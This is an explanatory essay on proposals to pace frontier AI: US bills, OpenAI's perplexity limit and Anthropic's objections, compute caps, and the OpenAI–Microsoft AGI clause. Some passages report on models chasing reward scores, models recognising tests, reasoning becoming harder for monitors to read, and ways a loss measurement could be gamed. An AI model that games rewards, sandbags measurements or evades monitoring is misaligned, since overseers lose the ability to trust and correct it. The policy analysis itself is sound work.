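Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained and published in October, has a similar test but a different decision-maker. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. AI companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment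 did not depend on the results. The consultant Neely (2026) explains in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that an evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a judge to block the model.

California's SB 53 also uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but to describe the kind of disaster a developer has to plan for, while Anthropic's draft uses them to describe what the government has to prove is about to happen. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

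Claude Opus 4 shows the problem with requiring proof. Anthropic's own policy required stronger protections because the company could not rule out a dangerous ability, but its draft bill would have favoured release, since no judge could have called the risk imminent on that evidence. Anthropic can fairly reply that blocking a model costs far more than adding safeguards, and that court review protects companies from officials who misuse their power. A law could meet both concerns by letting officials require extra safeguards when the evidence is unclear and reserving court approval for a full ban. Anthropic said it would revise the draft after the criticism (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

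Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a full licensing regime and says it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Regulators would not have to spot a dangerous model in time, because developers would have to submit every covered model. But approval before release does little about a model that its developer uses only internally, for example to speed up its own research.

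The draft SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The sponsors describe the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stricter rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

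Hashim and colleagues consider this bill the strongest of the three in Congress, but warn that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that time. Until the measures started, the country would depend on the judgement of the Commerce Secretary, who would have emergency powers to halt a model almost at once.

### A legal limit on growth

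The SAFE AI Act draft is also the first of these bills to deal directly with pacing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Evaluators working inside a company could see whether people still directed the research, so this requirement may be easier to enforce than a numerical limit.

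A limit on inputs such as training compute would be easy to check, but it would slow progress less than it appears to. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a company that kept its training compute constant would still gain as much each year as if it had used 2.8 times more. If CAISI let compute double every year, the combined effect would be like a 5.7-fold annual increase in compute. To limit the combined effect to a doubling, companies would have to cut their training compute by about 30% a year, and CAISI would have to keep revising the cut as estimates of efficiency changed.

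A limit on capabilities would avoid this problem because it would cover improvement from any source. But it would bring back the difficulties of measuring a slope, such as choosing a baseline and collecting months of data to detect a change. CAISI and the companies would also have to agree on a measure of capability, and OpenAI and Anthropic already disagree about whether perplexity would be a good one for voluntary limits.

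## OpenAI's proposal to limit training by perplexity, and Anthropic's reply

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree to limit how well their new models can predict text. The measure would be pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which falls as prediction improves. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, giving Anthropic's own pretraining losses and arguing that a limit based mainly on this measure would not work. Both companies want to slow down before AI can improve itself without human oversight, but they disagree about what to measure.

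### What OpenAI published

Pachocki argues that AI's intelligence comes from one process, training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge body of data, and that most AI techniques only make use of that intelligence. On this view, progress in prediction is a better guide to AI as a whole than any single test. He acknowledges that publishing the figures helps competitors see where OpenAI stands, but thinks the need for shared safety measures is urgent enough to justify it.

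OpenAI measured 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of held-out text from its own codebase (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The latest figures below come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site 机器之心.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
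| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.73 | 2.1 |
| Where Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but writes that he does not know what they will be. At a perplexity of 2, a model is on average as unsure of the next token as someone guessing a coin toss. Capabilities should not change in any special way at that value, because splitting the same files into longer tokens would raise every figure in the table.

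Until early 2026 the loss fell by only about 0.022 a year, according to Cotra and colleagues. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If that continues, the loss of OpenAI's best internal model will fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months, in February 2027, and to 0.68 in four months, in late March. Extending the old trend from the end of 2025, when the loss was about 0.90, would have put 0.70 nine years away.

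The recent pace may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. The recent steep fall could therefore be OpenAI catching up. The average fall since GPT-3.5 is about 0.065 a year, which would still bring OpenAI to 0.70 around May 2027 and to 0.68 around September. The window is probably less than a year away at either rate, so companies that want a limit there have little time to agree on one.

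The choice of test text is another source of doubt. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested that the curve's shape could be a measurement artefact, since recent models train on more code and OpenAI tested them on code. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Unlike a plot against dates, this would help separate the effect of larger training runs from the effect of better methods.

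### A metric to stop, a milestone to restart

Under Pachocki's plan, developers would agree on a first limit and promise not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. They would then agree on the next limit and the next milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

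Pachocki chose that example because he expects such methods to work less well as loss falls. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which he also predicts that models will become more aware of when someone is training or testing them. He therefore wants companies to agree, before anyone uses such a model, on how to evaluate it and how to attack the argument that it is safe.

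One large advantage of Pachocki's limit over an if-then commitment is that it isn't tied to a specific dangerous ability, so nobody has to foresee a danger and write a test for it. Companies can also measure loss before post-training, before they turn the model into an agent. Unlike a benchmark with a maximum score, loss does not saturate easily.

The milestone is the weaker half of the design. If a new monitor catches 95% of the sabotage that researchers plant in a test, someone has to decide whether it counts as a successor, and a company waiting at the limit has a strong incentive to decide that it does. The 95% may also overstate how well the monitor works in normal use if models recognise the test. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone will soon find a way to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

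OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since backed the idea. On 30 November they proposed that companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested using perplexity to measure this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

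That confirms the essay was more than one scientist's opinion. It is still unclear how to convert a loss into a distance from human ability, since nobody knows where a model with a loss of 0.70 falls on a human scale. Pachocki's essay also does not name who would judge whether a company has kept to a limit, and OpenAI employees told early critics that it was not yet a specific proposal.

### Converting tokens to bytes

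One early criticism concerned fairness. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models cut text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so the average loss per token is lower even if the model is no better. Dividing by the length of the text solves this:

loss per byte = loss per token × number of tokens / number of bytes

Suppose two companies test their models on the same file of 1,200 bytes.

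| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 300 | 400 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Total loss on the file | 240 | 252 |
| Loss per byte | 0.20 | 0.21 |

With a limit of 0.70 per token, B would have to stop and A could continue, although A's model predicts the file better. The totals are comparable because multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives the probability of the whole file, however a company splits it into tokens. Three OpenAI employees responded to the criticism by saying that the adjustment was not hard, and the arithmetic supports this.

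OpenAI's own curve may need the same correction. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that it does not account for a change in how OpenAI split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer vocabulary is larger, which tends to make tokens longer and raise the loss per token, so the uncorrected curve could understate progress over that period.

Losses on different texts are still not directly comparable when measured per byte. Anthropic's published losses run from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.225 for its best internal model in November 2026. These are far below OpenAI's, but OpenAI tested on private code that Anthropic does not have. The proportional changes are easier to compare. OpenAI's loss fell by 26% from GPT-3.5 to its latest internal model, and Anthropic's fell by 28% from Claude 1 to its own latest.

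A common limit would require companies to measure perplexity on the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a reasonable third party could put one together fairly easily. The text would have to be new or secret, because a model trained on it would predict it too well. Unlike with most tests, companies would have no reason to cheat by training on the text, since that would make their models appear to be over the limit.

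### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he considers it a much better guide to ability than training compute. His first objection to using loss as a limit is that it misses everything models gain from reinforcement learning. Both companies' data show how large those gains can be. The scores below, listed by 机器之心, are on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

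| Model | Log-perplexity | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o3 is 22 points more capable than GPT-4o, though the two models have almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a 22-point lead multiplies the odds of a correct answer by nine. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable.

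The three Claude models came out over eight months, from June 2024 to February 2025. They gained 10.5 points with no change in loss, a rate of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that the record across all companies rose at almost the same rate in that period, so a limit on loss would hardly have slowed Anthropic in those months.

Better pretraining has mattered more in 2026, but the gain in ability from a given fall in loss still varies. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, Anthropic's loss fell by only 0.002 and its index score rose by 4.7 points. An internal model from August had a loss 0.010 lower than Fable 5.1's but scored only 1.2 points higher, perhaps because Anthropic had not finished the model's post-training. Cotra and colleagues found something similar at OpenAI, where the fall in loss sped up by a factor of four to ten but index scores did not rise correspondingly faster.

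### How much a limit would slow progress

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at the nonprofit Aether, tried to estimate how fast models would keep improving if their loss stayed fixed. Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models (models whose weights anyone can download) released between January 2025 and July 2026. They had from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Each had a score on Epoch AI's index and a base model (the version before post-training) that Ivanov could test. Ivanov excluded one large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it did not fit on the available machine.

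Ivanov measured each base model's loss on nine datasets of web text, code and other material, all newer than the models' training data, and corrected for differences in tokens. The next step was to fit a simple equation:

index score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

Here c is the yearly gain among models with equal loss, estimated at 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group were improving by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the normal pace would remain under the limit (interval 35 to 75%).

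| Share of the normal pace that remains | Points a year | Time to gain 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no limit) | 13.3 | 18 months |
| 75% | 10.0 | 24 months |
| 52% | 6.9 | 35 months |
| 35% | 4.7 | 52 months |

Ivanov infers that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading closed models. This is an upper limit because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would move people and computing power to post-training, where progress would probably speed up.

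This is a good estimate of what happened, but a limit could slow progress by more than half. Post-training may run out of easy gains without better base models to work on. Some open-weight developers may also have improved their models by training them on the outputs of stronger closed ones, and those gains would end if the closed models stopped improving too. On the other hand, the Claude models of 2024 and early 2025 suggest that a leading company can sometimes progress at full pace at constant loss. But those gains came while companies were learning to train reasoning models, and companies may not be able to repeat them.

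The study addresses Ord's concern about code more clearly. Losses on code, web text and the other material were strongly correlated, and substituting one for another barely changed the result. Lourie and colleagues had found that switching between code and web text could reverse which of two training datasets seemed better. The choice of text may therefore matter less for comparing whole generations of models than for comparing two similar models.

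### Making a model look worse

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could raise their measured loss with almost no effort. Developers usually want good scores and may cheat to get them, but a limit would give them a reason to want bad scores, and it is easier to make a capable model look bad than to make a weak one look good.

Both Ivanov and Larsen's group use the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so its average loss is infinite too. Yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this at once, but a milder version would be harder to see. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in the test text are of some unimportant kind, such as an unusual way of indenting code, and that the company trains its model to give them a thousandth of the right probability. The average loss rises by

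0.01 × log 1,000 = 0.01 × 6.9 = 0.069

A model at 0.69, in the middle of Pachocki's window, would then show a loss of 0.76, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra. The company could undo the change with a little extra training after the measurement.

Companies might not need to cheat to raise a model's loss. 机器之心 lists several of Kaplan's examples of ordinary technical choices that can do so without harming the model that comes out of reinforcement learning. Developers usually make smaller training adjustments towards the end of pretraining, and they could change this schedule. They could add other training goals alongside next-token prediction, or replace it with a method such as text diffusion, which fills in a whole passage by gradually removing noise. They could also let the format of the test text drift from what the model is used to.

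Kaplan also argues that a company could raise its pretraining loss without losing sales, because customers don't pay for a low loss. To lower its score on a broad test of abilities, the company would have to sell a worse product or deliberately misreport results, which auditors would be more likely to catch.

Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives unless a company sabotages it. Larsen and colleagues would counter sabotage by having technical auditors read the training code and data and train the model further to bring out any hidden ability. These audits should work against the indentation trick. They would work less well if a company had a legitimate reason for a new training method, because auditors would have to decide what the loss would have been under the old one.

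The need for verification complicates the proposal. A company can calculate a loss in an afternoon, but to trust the number, a rival needs access to the training process, which is among the things AI companies guard most closely.

### More pressure on reinforcement learning

The third objection is about safety. If companies could not improve pretraining, Kaplan expects them to take smaller, cheaper base models and train them with much more reinforcement learning. They might also add ordinary next-token prediction to that later stage, where it would not count toward the limit.

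Kaplan thinks this would produce less trustworthy models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards. If one rewards the wrong thing, heavy training amplifies the mistake, and the model may learn to chase scores instead of doing the task. Kaplan links some recently reported alignment incidents to faulty environments. In his experience, stronger base models also generalise better from training meant to make them behave well.

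As evidence, Anthropic published the results of automated alignment audits of four models that had gone through post-training together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67.

The order fits the argument, but the evidence is thin, as Kaplan acknowledges. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, and that awareness may explain part of its better score. The comparison varied the base model, not the amount of reinforcement learning. To test Kaplan's prediction, Anthropic would have to use extra reinforcement learning to make a small model as capable as a large one, then audit both.

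OpenAI has the opposite worry, that better base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. It has found that models can complete more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls, and reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when told to. Kaplan accepts these findings but replies that the models used as monitors will get stronger too, and that limiting pretraining without limiting reinforcement learning would be the greater risk.

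Each company may be right about the danger it warns of, and no published experiment compares the two dangers. But Kaplan's objection applies mainly to a limit on pretraining alone, whereas Pachocki asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". If those limits also covered post-training, companies would have less reason to shift their effort to it.

### Whether the abilities have to be predictable

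Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and his complaint also applies to Pachocki's window. Pachocki extrapolates from OpenAI's recent experience without naming any ability. Du and colleagues found their bend at a loss of 2.2 only after testing the models.

*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains the Direct Approach, a method two researchers proposed in 2023. Human text has some unpredictability that no model can remove, so loss has a floor above zero. The gap between a model's loss and that floor is roughly the evidence each token gives a perfect judge trying to tell the model's writing from a person's. A judge who wants odds of 100 to 1 needs evidence of ln 100, or 4.6, which takes 46 tokens if the gap is 0.1 and 4,600 tokens, about the length of a short scientific paper, if the gap is 0.001.

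Liu used this method to calculate that a model able to write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of global GDP. Less than three years later, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics for a tiny fraction of that. The derivation may be sound, but it doesn't estimate the cost of solving such problems, because a proof can be correct and important without being indistinguishable from one a person wrote.

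The floor also affects how much progress a given drop in loss represents, and Pachocki lists its unknown position among the difficulties of his proposal. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.50, going from 0.732 to 0.70 would remove 14% of the avoidable loss. If the floor is 0.65, the same drop would remove 39%.

So nobody can defend 0.70 as the point where danger begins. Larsen and colleagues are not very troubled by this, because they think AI progress should slow down now anyway, given how poor today's alignment methods and security are. For people who share that view, it matters more that developers adopt the same limit than that the limit is correct.

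That answer will not persuade a sceptic, because a limit on loss would stop companies within months whether or not anything dangerous had appeared. An arbitrary limit is also easy to challenge. A company that reached 0.70 and found nothing alarming could reasonably ask why the limit was not 0.65, and its rivals would have no evidence to offer in reply.

### Anthropic's alternative

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model. These include a broad index of abilities after post-training, such as the ECI, and internal tests of whether a model can escape monitoring. Anthropic would also track how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain in it. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept evaluators working inside the companies, who would test the strongest internal models before release.

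Before the reply, Mowshowitz had criticised Anthropic for preferring tests of ability without naming a concrete metric. Kaplan's answer is more complete, and it does not obviously favour his own company. In November, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on its index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2 and 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal setup, but could test OpenAI's only as the public can use them. On those scores, a limit on the index would stop Anthropic first, unless OpenAI's unreleased model, whose score Anthropic does not know, is stronger.

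Limiting training by an index would be more complex, because index scores and estimates of AI's effect on research are both uncertain. Companies would also learn a model's score only after building it. Loss could serve as a first check, with the index as the limit. Evaluators would prepare when loss fell sharply, and the later tests would determine whether the company had to stop.

### Limits on compute

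Other proposals avoid scoring models. One is to limit computing power, but Anthropic's disclosures weaken the case for limits on single training runs. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and often far fewer. That figure is also the threshold in California's SB 53. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier below it, even with no restraint on its internal research. Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

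Kaplan still calls total computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning. A cap on total compute would limit how much computing a company uses to improve AI, across all its projects. Stein-Perlman prefers such caps to a limit on perplexity, which does not stop a company from discovering better methods while it waits.

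Deciding what to count is the hard part. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that slows progress when companies use less compute on the listed activities, holds up when companies relabel their work, and can be applied consistently by reasonable experts. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three conditions, but they exclude some safety work and some services for outside users. These exclusions are meant to let companies spend their remaining compute on making AI safer and to keep access to strong models from being confined to a few firms. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, and they ignore activities that need little compute.

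A fixed cap would weaken as AI took over more of the research. In Redwood Research's formula, if staff work four times as fast with the same computing power, research goes 4^0.55, or 2.1, times as fast. If computing power has the remaining exponent of 0.45, a regulator would have to cut research compute to 18% of its old level to cancel that gain, and cut it again the next time the AI doing the research improved. This is a far larger intervention than "cap" suggests, though its size depends on the exponent, which is uncertain.

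### Waiting before a model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead suggests a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor, so that evaluators can test it. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has also chosen to delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and to spend the time on alignment research and on protecting its weights from theft.

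A fixed waiting period becomes stricter as progress speeds up. If a much stronger model arrives every six months, a 90-day wait keeps researchers on the older model half the time. If one arrives every three months, they are always one generation behind, and if one arrives every six weeks, they are two behind. A compute cap, by contrast, becomes weaker as progress speeds up unless someone keeps lowering it.

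How much a wait delays progress depends on how much the new model would have helped. METR's experiment with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 implied that the newer model might make overall progress about 1.25 times as fast. At that rate, 90 days without it would delay progress by about 18 days. If a future model doubled the pace, the same wait would delay progress by 45 days. The rule therefore slows progress only slightly while AI contributes little to research, and slows it more when AI contributes a lot, which is when Amodei and Pachocki both want to slow down.

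It still requires some judgement. Unless the wait applies to every new model, someone has to define "much stronger", which again requires a score. If it does apply to every new model, companies could improve one model in many small steps and argue that none of them produced a new one. Outsiders would also have trouble checking which model a company's engineers were using on a given day, so the rule would depend on on-site evaluators.

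Each of these tools lets unused progress build up, a problem that Larsen and colleagues call overhang. Under a loss limit, companies keep finding better training methods that they are not allowed to use. After a year of such improvements at OpenAI's recent pace, the first model trained once the limit ends could lower the loss by 0.156 in a single step, and anyone who stole the methods could do the same without waiting. A compute cap leaves companies with unused computing power that they can switch back to research, and a waiting period leaves them with a finished model that nobody may yet use for research.

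Larsen and colleagues still think a loss limit would be better than nothing, because the delay is valuable in itself and companies could lift the limit gradually. They rate it below compute caps and waiting periods, partly because today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a Superhuman AI Researcher. In that case, a company could obey the limit and still reach the point it was meant to delay.

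## The declaration of AGI in the OpenAI and Microsoft contract

Pachocki's plan would let a company cross a limit once it had reached a safety milestone, but it leaves open who would decide whether it had. A similar gap had already existed in OpenAI's contract with its largest investor, Microsoft. For several years, Microsoft stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly an AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The companies rewrote these terms in October 2025 and again in April 2026, and little in the contract now depends on AGI.

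### A licence that would end with AGI

Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, according to Fortune (2025), and could sell products based on OpenAI's models. When OpenAI announced the partnership in 2019, it offered Microsoft a licence only to "pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights would end.

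OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". This works as a statement of purpose, but a contract must also specify which work counts and which people the systems have to outperform. Metaculus's forecasting question on general AI at least lists the tests a system must pass.

OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune writes that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the companies' 2023 agreement defined AGI more concretely. OpenAI would reach it only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. If both reports are right, OpenAI made the decision but had to apply a financial test.

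### What $100 billion in profit would prove

Accountants can check a company's profits, and courts are used to handling disputes about them. But profit also depends on prices, costs and competition. If a rival started a price war, OpenAI could move further from "AGI" without its models getting any worse. Windows Central compared the $100 billion definition with OpenAI's forecast of $44 billion in losses before its first profit in 2029. On that forecast, OpenAI could build a system that outperformed people at every job and still be years away from meeting the contract's definition.

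Using earnings to identify AGI can lead to errors in both directions. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Definition of AGI* that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) note in *Position* that a company may have a very capable system but be unable to sell its work for legal or ethical reasons.

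Even the reported wording was open to dispute, because it referred to systems with the *ability* to generate $100 billion. A system that earns $10 billion a year would need ten years to reach that total. Whether it counts as AGI in its first year depends on how many years of future earnings the person deciding is willing to include.

The figure makes more sense as a commercial term. OpenAI had capped its early investors' returns, so this definition would have protected Microsoft's rights until OpenAI could pay those investors in full. Under this definition, Microsoft could estimate what it would receive before its rights ended, which it could not do under the charter's definition.

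### The panel, and what replaced it

In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI (Microsoft, 2025). The panel's decision would therefore not affect those rights, but other rights and payments still depended on it.

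The companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for establishing it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Sale of OpenAI's models to developers through other clouds | Not until AGI | Allowed |
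| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Compute limits if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI | Until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |

Microsoft (2026) says the payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), an analysis for investors, puts the cap at $38 billion and expects OpenAI to reach it around 2028.

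The AGI clause no longer applies to the revenue share or the exclusive licence. Willison and The Decoder both concluded that the clause was gone, but the April announcement did not mention the panel, the research methods or the compute limits. Microsoft's access to research methods, which covers models meant only for internal use, may therefore still end early if the panel verifies AGI. In that case, Microsoft could lose at most the years of access remaining until the end of 2030.

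In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president Greg Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition or a test. A year earlier, Microsoft's lawyers would have had to ask whether Brockman's remark was the first step towards a declaration, but the contract had since changed and the remark had no effect on the revenue share.

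Amazon's investment contract with OpenAI may contain a similar milestone. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that Amazon would invest $15 billion immediately and $35 billion more if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock market listing. Amazon's later filings confirm that a listing can force it to invest the rest. They also describe a "Mandatory Funding Event" that would give Amazon five business days to buy its remaining shares, but GeekWire found that Amazon had redacted the definition. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied the reported AGI trigger, according to Mentat's *The $35 billion on five days' notice*, so the redacted event may be unrelated to AGI.

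### How a vague milestone becomes a bargaining chip

OpenAI could benefit from the clause without ever declaring AGI. Suppose that, under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were worth $6 billion a year and would continue to the end of 2030 unless the panel verified AGI first. If the panel did so at the start of 2027, Microsoft would lose four years of payments, or $24 billion. If Microsoft put the chance of this at 25%, its expected loss would be $6 billion, and it would have reason to give up something worth almost that much to remove the clause.

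The April deal looks like a trade of this kind. Microsoft got payments that a declaration of AGI could no longer end early, and OpenAI got a cap on their total and the freedom to sell through Microsoft's competitors. The companies haven't described the deal this way, and OpenAI had other reasons to want more cloud providers.

A vague definition also gives the other party a reason to dispute any declaration. Before a panel, Microsoft would have had to argue that OpenAI's models fell short of human ability, even though it was selling them to businesses by promoting their capabilities. OpenAI would have had an incentive to present its best results as typical.

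The panel made a premature declaration less likely to succeed, but it didn't make the milestone clearer. Microsoft's announcement did not name the experts, explain how they would be chosen or include the definition they would apply. Unless the private contract was much more exact, the companies could not predict how strict the panel would be or plan for the year their rights would change. Both companies can budget around a fixed date and a dollar cap, even if these are arbitrary.

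### A grid of levels

Researchers have tried to make AGI easier to judge by replacing the single milestone with a scale. "Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies systems by performance, or how well they do a task compared with people, and generality, or how wide a range of tasks they can do that well. Each system is either narrow or general, and has one of five levels of performance above ordinary software.

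| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the chess computer | None |
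| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

To be a Competent AGI, a system has to reach the median on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but it does not need a body. The grid compares the system only with people who have the relevant skill, such as fluent, literate adults for writing in English. This is a demanding standard, because a Competent AGI would have a wider range of professional skills than any living person. Hardly anyone is as good as the median lawyer at law, the median programmer at coding and the median translator at translation.

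Morris and colleagues did not choose the tasks or the share of them that a system must pass, so the grid is not a test. They expected that share to be very high but below 100%. Suppose a model reaches the median on 176 of a benchmark's 200 tasks, or 88%. It is a Competent AGI if the rule requires 85%, but only an Emerging AGI if the rule requires 90%.

The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that the grid treats generality as all or nothing. They proposed five levels for generality as well, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). This would describe uneven systems better but also give the parties to a contract more thresholds to choose from.

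### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues went further in 2025 and gave models a numerical score. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide these abilities into ten domains using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

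| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

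The zeros for storing memories mean that neither model could, for example, recall the next day how a user's draft novel ended. The project has not published scores for newer models. Its web page listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the 2025 scores in November. Anyone can grade a newer model by hand, but different graders may reach different totals.

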